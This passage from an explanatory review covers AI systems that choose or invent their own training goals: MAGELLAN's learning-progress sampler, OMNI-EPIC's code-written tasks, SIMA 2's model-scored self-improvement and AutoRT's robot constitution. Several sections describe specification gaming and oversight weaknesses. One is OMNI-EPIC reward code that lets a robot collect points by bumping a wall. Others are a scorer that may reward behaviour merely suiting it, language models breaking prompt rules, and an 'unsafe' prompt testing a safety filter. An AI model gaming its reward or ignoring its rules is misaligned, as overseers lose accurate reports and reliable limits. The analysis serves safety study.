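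People also seem to follow learning progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among learning activities and found evidence that they monitor their learning progress, which can keep them from wasting effort on things they cannot learn. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children could switch characters whenever they liked, and they tended to pick ones that were newer to them and offered more learning progress.

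### Absolute learning progress

Gaven, Carta and colleagues, in *MAGELLAN*, use the size of the change in success rate and ignore its direction:

$$\mathrm{ALP}_t(g)=\big|\,C_t(g)-C_{t-N}(g)\,\big|$$

Here C_t(g) is the current estimate of the probability that the agent reaches goal g, C_{t−N}(g) is the estimate from N updates earlier, and ALP stands for absolute learning progress.

Without the absolute value, a goal on which the agent is getting worse would have negative progress, and the sampler would avoid it just when the agent needed to practise it. Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones. *CURIOUS* (2018), an earlier system for simulated robots, used absolute progress to send the agent back to skills it was forgetting. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, make the same argument to cognitive scientists, whose formulas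 for curiosity often use signed progress.

MAGELLAN's sampler sets aside a share ε of its choices for random picks and makes the rest in proportion to absolute learning progress. With n goals, the probability of choosing goal g is

$$P(g)=\frac{\varepsilon}{n}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\mathrm{ALP}(g)}{\sum_{g'}\mathrm{ALP}(g')}.$$

The random share starts at 1, when the system has no estimates worth using, and falls to 0.2. For four goals at a random share of 0.2, the calculation looks like this:

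| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | ALP | Random part | Progress part | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grasp desk" | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| "grow carrot" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 5% | 46% | 51% |
| "grow desk" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| "grow cow" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5% | 31% | 36% |

The agent spends about half its practice on growing carrots, where it is improving fast, and over a third on growing cows, which it is forgetting how to do. Growing a desk is impossible and gets only random picks. Every goal on the list gets some of these picks, so designers who never want the agent to practise a goal have to take it off the list.

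Learning progress affects only which goal the agent practises next. The policy still earns its reward for reaching the goal. If the designers rewarded it for progress itself, it could gain by doing badly now in order to improve later.

A drawback of the absolute value is that chance differences between two estimates no longer cancel out. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a goal stays at 50%, and the designers compare its last 50 attempts with the 50 before. The two measured rates will differ by about 0.08 on average, which is four times the real progress on "grasp desk". Goals at 0% or 100% produce no such false progress, so noisy estimates push practice back towards goals of medium difficulty.

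### Predicting success instead of measuring it

The hard part is estimating the success rates. In the main experiment, Gaven and colleagues gave the agent 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes, an average of 20 attempts per goal. Separate records for each goal would stay nearly empty for most of training. Pausing to test the agent on every goal would take at least 25,000 extra episodes each time. The experimenters could also group goals and pool the results, but then someone has to know beforehand which goals belong together.

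MAGELLAN trains a language model to predict the success rates. The agent is itself a language model, a version of Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, which reads a description of the scene and the goal and outputs an action. A second copy of the model reads the same text and outputs the probability that the agent will reach the goal. The predictor works in four steps:

1. The system records each episode's goal and whether the agent reached it, and keeps the latest 5,000 records.
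2. At regular intervals it trains the predictor on a sample of these records, with recent ones more likely to be in the sample. The loss for one record is −[r log C(g) + (1 − r) log(1 − C(g))], where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the agent reaches a goal three times in ten, the average loss is lowest when the predictor outputs 0.3.
3. After every update, the system saves the predictor's weights. It keeps the last 100 versions.
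4. To estimate progress on a goal, it runs the newest and the oldest saved versions on that goal and takes the absolute difference between their outputs.

The system saves whole predictors, not just their past outputs, so it can estimate progress even on goals the agent has never tried. The language model also lets the system apply what it learns about one goal to another. After the agent repeatedly succeeds at growing carrots, for example, its predicted success rate for growing cucumbers rises too, without separate practice on cucumbers.

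Gaven and colleagues call this ability metacognitive, although the predictor learns only from the record of successes and failures and does not inspect the policy. The predictor and policy share a frozen base model but have separate trained weights. When both used the same trained weights, agents learned more slowly and never mastered the hardest goals, which the predictor grouped with the impossible ones. Agents whose predictor used the base model's representations unchanged got no further than growing plants.

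### Results in Little-Zoo

The experiments took place in Little-Zoo, a text world built on the Playground environment that IMAGINE used. Water makes a plant grow, a grown plant makes a herbivore grow, and a grown herbivore makes a carnivore grow. Picking something up takes at least two actions, and growing a lion takes at least ten. A goal consists of an instruction and a starting scene, which gives about 20 million combinations. Of the 25,000 sampled for training, 80% are impossible, 16% involve grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. Recognising an impossible goal takes some knowledge of the world. For example, the agent can't grow a coyote without water, because the coyote needs a grown herbivore, which needs a grown plant, which needs water.

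The experimenters compared MAGELLAN with three other samplers, running each eight times. One chose goals uniformly at random, one kept a separate success record for each goal, and one kept a record for each of five expert-defined groups: the four categories of possible goals and a group for all the impossible ones. MAGELLAN's agents reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories. Agents using random sampling or separate records did not, and those with separate records never mastered the carnivore goals.

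The sampler with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, largely because of its random picks. It picks a random group and then a goal within it, so carnivore goals and impossible goals each get one random pick in five. MAGELLAN picks among individual goals, so carnivore goals get only one random pick in a thousand, while impossible goals get four in five. Even with perfect predictions, MAGELLAN would spend 16% of its later episodes on impossible goals. The expert groups are a strong advantage, though, because someone had to identify every impossible goal in advance. Gaven and colleagues expected the grouped sampler to fail completely without a separate group for these goals.

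They also tested the predictions on goals held out of training. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual success rates over the course of training, where 0 is perfect:

| Category of unseen goal | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
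| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The separate records have no data on unseen goals, so they always predict failure. This happens to be right for carnivores, which the agents using those records never learned to grow. MAGELLAN overestimated success on unseen carnivore goals because the policy's skill carried over to new goals less well than the predictor's estimates implied.

In the last experiment, the researchers stopped a single MAGELLAN run at ten points, 50,000 episodes apart, and replaced every goal with an unseen one. From each point, they continued training with each of the four samplers for another 50,000 episodes. When the agent was making no progress on any goal at the swap, MAGELLAN had no advantage, and the expert groups produced new progress sooner. When the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN continued with the new carnivore goals and did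 as well as the expert groups. After late swaps, agents with random choice or separate records got worse and did not recover within the 50,000 episodes. The new goals belonged to the same categories as the old ones, so the experiment is evidence that the predictions transfer to new objects and scenes, but not to new kinds of task. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

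### Successors and rivals

The same research group reused the sampler in *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents on 17 goals in a harder world, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft called Crafter. A language model, Mistral 7B, picks subgoals, and a much smaller network carries them out. The sampler estimates progress from the agent's current situation, since placing a table is much easier for an agent that already carries wood. HERAKLES improved more slowly than the other systems at first but kept improving after they levelled off. All the systems compared used MAGELLAN's sampler, so these results are evidence for the two-level design, not for the sampler.

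In HERAKLES, the small network normally trains on a goal with some examples from other goals mixed in, to limit forgetting. Without these examples, its score on the game's benchmark after 250,000 steps was about 10 instead of 15. Carta and colleagues also describe a problem in which a goal with a low predicted success rate gets no practice and so never improves. They avoid it by giving subgoals a minimum chance of selection once the small network has had some success and training on them. MAGELLAN's random picks have a similar effect.

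Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) show in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* that practising the goal with the most expected progress is optimal if all goals matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practising it does not change how much the agent can learn later. The last two conditions rarely hold. Practising wood collection, for example, is useful partly because a pickaxe requires wood. They also note that past progress gives no reason to prefer one never-solved goal over another, even if the agent is ready for only one of them.

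To address this, before training they had a language model judge which goals would help with which others and what the agent should be able to do before attempting each one. They tested the method on 256 text goals in Craftax, a game of exploring, gathering and crafting. Choosing goals by absolute learning progress alone worked better than choosing at random or preferring goals of medium difficulty. For agents that could reuse learned skills as subroutines, adding the language model's judgements raised the average success rate from 25.5% to 31.3%. For agents that couldn't, the judgements sped up early learning but made little difference by the end of training.

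The gains looked much larger when only one goal counted. On placing a furnace, agents with the added judgements reached 79%, while agents that followed progress alone stayed at 0%. However, the progress-only sampler was at a severe disadvantage in this test because it could give extra practice only to the target goal, where it had no progress to detect.

Leaving aside some rescaling, this sampler scores each goal as

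$$S(g)=\mathrm{ALP}(g)^{\rho}\,\big[\,w(g)+\alpha D(g)\,\big],$$

where w(g) is the importance the designers give the goal, D(g) is its estimated usefulness for other unsolved goals, and ρ and α are constants. If designers set w(g) to zero because they do not want a goal, the agent can still practise it heavily as a step towards something they do want.

Some systems do not predict progress separately, and some do better with another signal. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains one language model both to judge which prompts are worth practising and to learn from them. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring progress only after the agent has had time to adapt to each task, but leaves this for future work. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes a language-model agent that forms hypotheses about its environment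 and acts to test them. The agent did best when it sought out situations that its hypotheses predicted badly. A version guided by learning progress did worse because of problems estimating that progress.

### Who supplies the goals

MAGELLAN selects goals but does not invent any. The experimenters wrote the instructions, generated the scenes and supplied the function that decides whether a goal has been reached. As with IMAGINE, anyone can therefore check the goals against the intended bounds before training starts. HERAKLES does not invent goals either, and Carta and colleagues suggest connecting it to a system that generates them. MAGELLAN's designers also decided that learning progress would determine what is worth practising. *Is this machine playing?* argues that across the field, an engineered signal usually still defines what counts as development.

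A MAGELLAN-style sampler needs a reliable success test. Suppose a system with such a sampler scored its own attempts, as LMA3 does with ChatGPT, and the agent stumbled on behaviour that the scorer wrongly accepted. The recorded success rate would rise, and the sampler would count the rise as learning progress and assign more practice to the misjudged goal.

### Interest that fades

The sampler picks a goal less often once the agent has mastered it. In the four-goal example, suppose the agent's success rate at growing carrots later settles at 95%, its success rate at growing cows recovers from 50% to 70%, and nothing else changes. Growing carrots then drops from 51% of the agent's practice to 5%, and growing cows rises to 85%. When the success rate for cows levels off too, no goal shows any progress, and the sampler that Pappalardo and colleagues built picks at random.

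No single goal stays preferred for long, which bears on whether this kind of training could give an agent a lasting goal of its own. The agent may still be able to grow carrots after it stops preferring that goal, and the preference can return if its success rate falls. A goal on which the agent keeps getting better and worse could take up a large share of practice indefinitely. Something like this happened late in MAGELLAN's training, when the agent had mastered nearly everything and the remaining progress came from a few carnivore goals on which its performance was unstable.

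## Writing new tasks for simulated worlds: OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2

The goal generators described so far worked inside worlds that never changed. IMAGINE's agent could never grow a lamp, and LMA3's generator, confined to a kitchen, proposed almost nothing but recipes. A generator can only recombine what its environment contains, so in a small world it soon runs out of new kinds of goals, however capable its language model is. A better sampler doesn't solve this, because it only chooses among existing goals.

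A *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on broad data and reused for many purposes, can add new tasks by writing reward functions for an existing world or by writing the world as well. Both methods rely on the simulator storing every object's position as numbers that a program can read. For the goal "cube on shelf", a few lines of code can compare the cube's coordinates with the shelf's. Such code takes almost no compute to run, unlike LMA3's calls to ChatGPT, and anyone who knows the programming language can read it. It can also keep a record of past events, which a goal like "jump twice" requires.

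### Goals as reward code

In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024) generate new goals for an agent without changing its world. A language model writes each goal as code for a reward function, guided by estimates of how learnable and difficult the goal is. A single agent trains on all the goals, and a sampler chooses among them by learning progress, as in MAGELLAN.

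In code, a test for something impossible, such as a floating cube, is as easy to write as a test for something useful, so it makes sense to measure the share of generated goals that the agent can learn. Pourcel and colleagues compared their method with an adaptation of *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), which writes whole environments, and their preliminary experiments suggested that their own method produced a higher proportion of learnable goals. But OMNI-EPIC trains a separate policy for each task, and Pourcel and colleagues had to adapt it to a single agent that learns all the tasks. The result is therefore better evidence about which method suits that kind of agent than about which writes better tasks in general.

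### Interest as a filter

Once a model can write any number of goals, learning progress is no longer enough to choose between them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways, making progress each time and never moving on to anything else. Researchers had tried to rule out such goals with formulas for novelty or diversity, but agents tend to satisfy the formula without doing what it was meant to encourage. For instance, an agent rewarded for novelty may produce endless trivial variations.

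Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the filter instead. People write about what they find interesting or dull, so a model trained on their writing should imitate that judgement. They tested this in Crafter, the game HERAKLES also used. They treated 15 collecting and crafting tasks as interesting and added 90 "boring" tasks, which were the same tasks with larger quantities ("collect 7 wood"), and 1,023 extremely hard ones. They gave GPT-3 a list of the tasks the agent already did well, and it labelled the remaining tasks as interesting or not. The sampler then multiplied the weight of every task it had labelled uninteresting by 0.001.

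If the 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed equal learning progress, a sampler that followed progress alone would give the interesting ones 14% of the practice. With the filter, they would get over 99%. Agents trained with the filter outperformed those that sampled tasks uniformly or by learning progress alone. However, the experimenters had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, so the gain depends on the model classifying tasks roughly as they did.

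### OMNI-EPIC step by step

OMNI-EPIC combines this idea with "environments programmed in code". It keeps an archive of tasks, each stored as an English description and a program, and adds new tasks in a loop.

1. *Retrieve.* The archive starts with three task descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal. The system picks a task at random and retrieves similar ones, up to five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed.
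2. *Propose.* Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, receives these examples and writes a description of a new task. Its prompt asks for one that the robot could learn and that is also novel, useful or surprising.
3. *Write the world.* The same model turns the description into a Python program for PyBullet, a physics simulator. The program lays out the scene, moves the objects, computes the reward, ends the episode and tests for success. If the program fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
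4. *Judge.* GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and outputs whether it is interesting. The system discards the task if not.
5. *Train.* A simulated R2D2 robot, which can drive, turn and jump, practises the task for two million steps, or about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts from the policy for the most similar task it has learned.
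6. *Check.* The success test runs on the trained robot. If the robot fails, the model revises the environment and training repeats. A task that still defeats the robot goes into the archive as a failure.

The archive lets the system adjust the difficulty. In one run, the robot learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the generator then combined the two. When the robot could not push a box across a moving platform, the generator left the box out of later platform tasks. The robot learned 16 tasks in this run and failed six, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting.

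Faldor and colleagues also changed the task generator in various ways and counted how many tasks the robot learned:

| Version of the task generator | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full version | 16 |
| Examples drawn at random from the archive, not by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| No request for learnable tasks in the prompt | 0 |

Each altered version appears to have had a single run, so the gap between 5 and 7 means little. The last row is more informative because the model proposed nothing the robot could learn when the prompt asked only for interesting tasks.

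To test how varied the tasks would become over a longer run, Faldor and colleagues ran 200 iterations without training, treating every task as learned. The generator produced tasks very different from the three it started with, including cleaning up a construction site, searching a two-storey building for a person, and playing one-on-one robot soccer. Versions that lacked the archive, or that neither prompted for interesting tasks nor checked for them, produced significantly less varied tasks. The researchers measured variety by converting each task's text and code into a point in two-dimensional space and counting how many grid cells the points filled.

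### What people judged

*OMNI-EPIC* includes a study in which fifty people watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and judged whether the robot had succeeded. Their answers agreed with the automatic success test 72.7% of the time. This figure does not show how many of the disagreements were failures counted as successes and how many were successes counted as failures. The study did not test whether the tasks were interesting.

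The evidence that the tasks were interesting comes from another language model. Faldor and colleagues counted the tasks that were new, neither too easy nor too hard, and eventually solved, then counted only those that a model also rated as interesting. The two counts were the same for OMNI-EPIC, which they took to mean that every learned task was interesting. But a model had already removed the uninteresting tasks before training, so a second model was likely to agree. OMNI-EPIC also beat the reduced versions on the first count, which is better evidence because it does not depend on a rating of interest. Faldor and colleagues could easily have asked people, since they built a game interface that lets people drive the robot through the generated tasks.

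### When the code and the description differ

OMNI-EPIC writes each task both as an English description and as a program, but the robot trains only on the program. According to one description, the robot must push a box against a two-metre wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. In the published code, the success test returns true if the robot touches the wall anywhere, so driving into it is enough. The reward function gives 10 points whenever the robot touches the wall, so the robot could collect them repeatedly by bumping into it and backing away. The trained robot may still have learned the task as described.

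Faldor and colleagues keep the success test separate from the reward function, arguing that the test is harder to exploit because the robot doesn't train on it. That holds only if the two functions make different mistakes, and here one model wrote both from the same description and used the same faulty contact check in each. If the test wrongly passes a policy, the task enters the archive as learned and can become an example for new tasks. The faulty policy can also become the starting point for another.

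The description of the construction site task also differs from its code. The description includes an excavator that swings its arm back and forth through half a circle, but in the code the excavator is a ball that travels in a full circle. The bins for debris are solid blocks, and a brick counts as placed once the robot has touched it and the brick touches the correct block. None of these differences is dangerous, but a reviewer who read only the English descriptions would approve different tasks from the ones the robot practises.

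### SIMA 2: one model sets tasks, another scores them

OMNI-EPIC's success tests need a simulator that gives a program access to object positions. Commercial video games generally don't provide this, and neither does the physical world. Faldor and colleagues tried having a model judge success from snapshots of the robot, but found such models too inaccurate at the time.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that relies on a judgement of this kind. SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional games as a person would, from the image on the screen, with a keyboard and mouse. It is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter language models, which the team trained further on recordings of people playing. In much of this data, one person gave instructions while another played. The team used three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat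 Simulator 3. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. People whom Google had hired to explore the games suggested most of these tasks.

After this the team tried self-improvement in worlds the agent had never trained in. A Gemini model, the *task setter*, watches the game as it runs and gives the agent instructions it can probably carry out from its current situation. A separate Gemini model, the *reward model*, receives the video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the rubric until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of attempts. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

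The first experiment used ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. To isolate the effect of practice, the team left out the task setter and supplied a fixed list of tasks, such as "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire". At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with several hours' experience of the game.

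These scores come from the same reward model that trained the agent, so a higher score could mean better play or just behaviour that suits the reward model. The comparison with people is also weak, since the rubric may favour tidy play that experienced players don't bother with. Elsewhere in the report, the team tested the agent in ASKA with automatic checks that read text on the screen. Those checks would have given an independent measure here.

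The second ASKA experiment used the whole system. The team prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering, crafting, using menus and building. The setter also received the agent's results, so it could return to skills the agent was weak at, such as using a crafting menu, which it had failed at first. After training, people gave the agent step-by-step instructions for working through the game's sequence of inventions. It got much further than the agent without this training and built a shelter within an hour. This is the stronger result because whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on the reward model.

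The third experiment used photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, that respond to keyboard and mouse. The agent practised navigation tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and improved on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, though it had not practised in those scenes. The reward model again supplied the scores. Genie 3 generates its scenes with a neural network, so a reviewer has no program to read beforehand, unlike with OMNI-EPIC.

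The team also measured how game training affected the model's other abilities. Compared with the original Gemini model, scores fell by about 8% on a coding benchmark, 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on graduate-level science questions. The team calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the last two drops. These figures cover the training on human data and human-supplied tasks, before the self-improvement experiments, so they don't show how practising self-generated tasks affects the model.

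### A task setter outside the agent

In SIMA 2, the network that plays the games never chooses a task, so the system is autotelic only if the task setter and the reward model count as parts of the agent. As the team describes it, training changes only the network that plays. The task setter's weights therefore stay fixed, although its choices still shift as it receives new results.

This separation makes the system easier to control. The goals pass from one model to the other as plain sentences, which developers can log and read. Developers can also change the goals without retraining the agent, and the team notes that rewording the setter's prompt is enough to shift the whole distribution of tasks. They could also place a filter between the two models. OMNI-EPIC already has one, because GPT-4o can reject a task before the robot trains on it. A filter would catch more in these systems than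 in LMA3, because they score an attempt only against the assigned task. An accident therefore can't become a new goal, as "waste food" seems to have done in LMA3.

However, the filter would see only the instructions, and the agent decides how to carry them out. In one demonstration, a user drew a tree on the screen and told SIMA 2 to find such an object and "interact with it in an appropriate way". The agent found a tree and chopped it down. Chopping down a tree is normal in a survival game but not in a public park, yet the instruction looks equally harmless in both.

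Separate components can also make the same mistakes. SIMA 2's task setter and reward model are both Gemini models, so if one wrongly accepts an instruction, the other may too. OMNI-EPIC uses a model from a different company to judge the proposals, which should make shared errors less likely, but Claude still writes both the task and the test for success.

### Which bounds had a test

OMNI-EPIC's prompt for the task generator ends by telling the model to ensure that designs "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics". Faldor and colleagues report no test of whether it does. The prompt also rules out tasks that involve grabbing, picking up or carrying objects, because the robot can't do these things. Yet the construction site task requires the robot to pick up pieces of debris and carry them one at a time. If the 200-task run used the published prompt, the model broke this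 specific rule, and it is unlikely to follow a vague one about human values more reliably.

The judgement of interest was tested, but only for variety. Under its prompt, a task needs only one of several qualities to pass, such as being novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, challenging enough, or useful according to humans. A surprising task can therefore pass even if nobody would want it done. The prompt omits the instruction about harm, which would take one line to add. Over a long run, a filter for novelty may even work against the intended bounds. It rejects tasks that resemble earlier ones, so as the archive fills with ordinary tasks, the generator has to move further from them to find new ones. The 200-task run shows this movement but no harmful results.

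The strongest limit on both systems is that all their tasks take place in simulation, so OMNI-EPIC's robot can't hurt anyone. But the simulator doesn't restrict the Python program around it, which could in principle delete files or open network connections. The prompt tells the model not to change the program's import statements, which would prevent some of this, but that is again only an instruction. The computer that runs the code would have to enforce any real limit.

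Faldor and colleagues regard the single simulator as a limitation. Their long-term aim is "Darwin completeness", the ability to generate any possible learning environment. The term comes from Jeff Clune, a co-author of *OMNI*, *OMNI-EPIC* and *SIMA 2*. To reach this aim, they suggest letting the model download, install and modify existing simulators, or write new ones. This would remove the only limit that doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

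All three papers briefly mention safety. Zhang and colleagues open by saying that the benefits of powerful AI depend on solving "the real, significant challenges of AI safety and existential risk". Faldor and colleagues add that systems which keep generating their own challenges carry distinct risks, and cite earlier work by Clune and others on the tension between control and creativity. The SIMA 2 team says that self-improvement in particular calls for responsible development. It worked with an internal responsibility team and gave early access only to a small group of academics and game developers. These access limits do not restrict which tasks the setter may give the agent.

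For now, most tasks are also acceptable because the worlds are simulated. SIMA 2's tests include fighting zombies in Minecraft and hunting deer in Valheim. But the team hopes eventually to transfer such skills to robots, and some tasks that are acceptable in a game will not be acceptable in the physical world.

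## Robots that propose their own tasks: AutoRT

Before SIMA 2, Google DeepMind let language models choose tasks for physical robots in offices where people worked. Its system, AutoRT, ran for seven months in four buildings. It used 53 robots, sometimes more than 20 at once, and recorded about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first system they know of in which robots controlled by language models drove around real settings, proposed their own goals and acted on them.

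AutoRT's purpose was to collect training data. Robots learn well from recordings of people operating them by remote control, but making these recordings usually requires one person per robot. With AutoRT, one person could supervise three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

### From a camera image to a task

Each robot had one arm, a camera on its head and a base that could drive around. AutoRT ran the following loop:

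1. *Explore.* The robot drives to a spot with objects to handle, staying inside a boundary set by the operators.
2. *Draw a controller.* AutoRT draws one of three ways to control the arm: a hand-checked script that picks up an object, a neural network called RT-2 that turns images and instructions into movements, or a human operator working by remote control. The odds depend mainly on how many robots each person is supervising.
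3. *Describe the scene.* A model that reads images writes a description of the scene and names some of the objects in it.
4. *Propose.* A language model receives this text, a list of rules and a note on the kind of task that suits the controller. It proposes three tasks for the script or ten for the other two controllers.
5. *Filter.* A second prompt asks a language model to assign each proposal to a controller or reject it with a reason. AutoRT picks one of the accepted tasks at random.
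6. *Attempt and score.* The controller attempts the task. The system then scores how different the recording looks from earlier ones, and the loop starts again.

The score in the last step measures novelty, so AutoRT has a goal generator but no self-computed reward for reaching a goal.

The generator could only propose tasks for objects the robot saw, so the team scattered toys, soda cans and other items around the buildings and swapped them every day. In a pilot study, the robot announced its novelty score aloud after each attempt, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise the score. The rearranged scenes included crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on top of chairs.

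| Controller | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking script | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

The picking script accounts for 95% of the attempts, and its prompt allows only tasks of the form "pick banana". Human operators carried out the more inventive tasks. The robots acted on goals that a language model proposed, but when they acted without a human operator, almost all of those goals were to pick something up.

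### The robot constitution

The rules in both prompts form what Ahn and colleagues call a *robot constitution*, a list of instructions in plain English. They took the idea partly from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. AutoRT's constitution has four groups of rules:

- *Foundational rules* adapt the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human, must protect itself, and must obey people, in that order of priority. Asimov put obedience above self-protection. Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because people were more likely to endanger these robots than the reverse. They also dropped Asimov's ban on letting people come to harm through inaction, since the robots could do so little.
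- *Safety rules* forbid tasks involving humans, animals or other living things, and contact with sharp or electrical objects.
- *Embodiment rules* forbid lifting anything heavier than a book and attempting anything that needs two arms.
- A *guidance rule* passes on a command from a person, if there is one, such as "collect gardening tasks".

The guidance rule lets people easily influence the robots' goals. In five test scenes, 61% of 75 proposals were relevant to the command when the prompt included it, compared with 28% when the prompt left it out. The robot could carry out 77% of the proposals made with the command and 83% of those made without it. When the experimenters paired verbs and objects at random, which produced tasks such as "open keyboard", only 52% were possible.

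The other rules are harder to apply than they look. Sample answers in the filter's prompt approve watering plants and putting beans into a coffee grinder, even though plants are living things and coffee grinders are usually electrical. The model that proposes tasks also broke rules in its own prompt. When asked how it would clean up a mess, it suggested unplugging a cable from the electronics on a desk and coiling it neatly.

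The filter also has less information than the proposing model because its prompt contains the rules and the proposed tasks but no description of the scene. It can reject "pick up the knife" from the wording, but it can't detect that moving a cup across a table is risky because a laptop is in the way.

Ahn and colleagues used physical safeguards and human supervision as well as prompts. The robots stopped if the force on a joint passed a threshold, and people could shut them down with a physical emergency button. Unless the workspace was fenced off, at least one person had to keep all the robots in sight. The team removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle, and human operators checked each task before carrying it out.

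### The filter in ordinary use

To test the filter, Ahn and colleagues labelled each of the 259 tasks that AutoRT proposed in 64 scenes as acceptable or not. They judged 31 unsuitable, so 88% of the proposals were acceptable before filtering. The filter rejected 17 of the 31 (55%), and 200 of the 214 tasks that remained (93%) were acceptable.

Of the 45 tasks the filter removed, 17 were unsuitable and 28 were acceptable, so most of its rejections were mistakes. It rejected 12% of the 228 acceptable tasks. Ahn and colleagues argue that rejecting too many tasks is better than rejecting too few. Losing some good tasks does little harm here, since the language model can easily propose more.

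The 55% figure comes from only 31 unsuitable tasks, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 38% to 71%. "Unsuitable" also covers both unsafe tasks and tasks the robot could not do, so the test doesn't show how often the filter caught a dangerous proposal.

All 14 unsuitable tasks that got past the filter came from the prompt for human operators, which excludes "boring pick and place" tasks and specifies "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions". Ahn and colleagues attribute the misses to this demand for variety. A model that has to avoid ordinary tasks is more likely to propose something the robot can't do or that the rules should have excluded. The filter may also have let more of these tasks through because its prompt describes this controller as asking a human for help, and a human can do more than a script. Ahn and colleagues do not say how many of the 259 proposals were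 meant for each controller, so miss rates can't be compared between controllers.

The human operators refused all 14 tasks. In AutoRT, a person always checked the tasks from the prompt that pushed hardest for variety before a robot attempted them. If the same prompt supplied tasks to RT-2 or the script, the remaining protection would be a supervisor watching several robots at once. If the system also trained on its accepted goals, the robot would then practise the tasks the filter had missed.

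### The filter under attack

The experimenters also set up five scenes containing things the robot was not supposed to touch, including sharp objects, people and lifelike toy animals. They used three prompts to propose tasks. The unsafe prompt asked for dangerous tasks and gave examples such as "pick pen and poke person". The minimal prompt left out the constitution, and the third included it. They tested each prompt with no filter, a filter without the constitution, and a filter with it.

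| Proposing prompt | Filter | Tasks remaining | Safe and feasible | Unsuitable tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | None | 49 | 13 (27%) | – |
| Unsafe | Minimal | 43 | 11 (26%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Unsafe | Constitution | 15 | 13 (87%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Minimal | None | 50 | 9 (18%) | – |
| Minimal | Minimal | 34 | 5 (15%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| Minimal | Constitution | 14 | 8 (57%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
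| Constitution | None | 50 | 35 (70%) | – |
| Constitution | Minimal | 39 | 26 (67%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Constitution | Constitution | 30 | 25 (83%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The last cell corrects an apparent misprint. Ahn and colleagues give 26/39, but only 15 of the 50 proposals were unsuitable. The filter passed 30 tasks, of which 25 were acceptable, so it let through five unsuitable ones and must have rejected the other ten. That is 10/15, or 67%, the same percentage as 26/39. The printed fraction also matches the one given for the safe share under the minimal filter.

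The constitution made a large difference to both proposing and filtering tasks. Without it, the filter was nearly useless. When given tasks proposed under the constitution, it rejected 9 of the 35 good tasks but only 2 of the 15 bad ones. Leaving the constitution out of the proposing prompt was no safer than asking for dangerous tasks, since 18% of the resulting proposals were acceptable, compared with 27% when the prompt asked for unsafe tasks. These low rates are less alarming given that the scenes were full of forbidden objects and the rules prohibit even cutting a piece of paper with scissors.

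Ahn and colleagues conclude that the constitution works best in both the proposing and filtering prompts. But the highest share of safe tasks, 87%, came from combining the unsafe proposing prompt with the constitutional filter, while using the constitution in both prompts gave 83%. These shares come from 15 and 30 tasks, too few for that difference to mean anything. The counts are more useful than the percentages. The first combination produced 13 good tasks and let two unsuitable ones through, while the second produced 25 and let five through. Adding the constitution to the proposing prompt therefore gave the robots more to do without making the tasks that passed the filter measurably safer.

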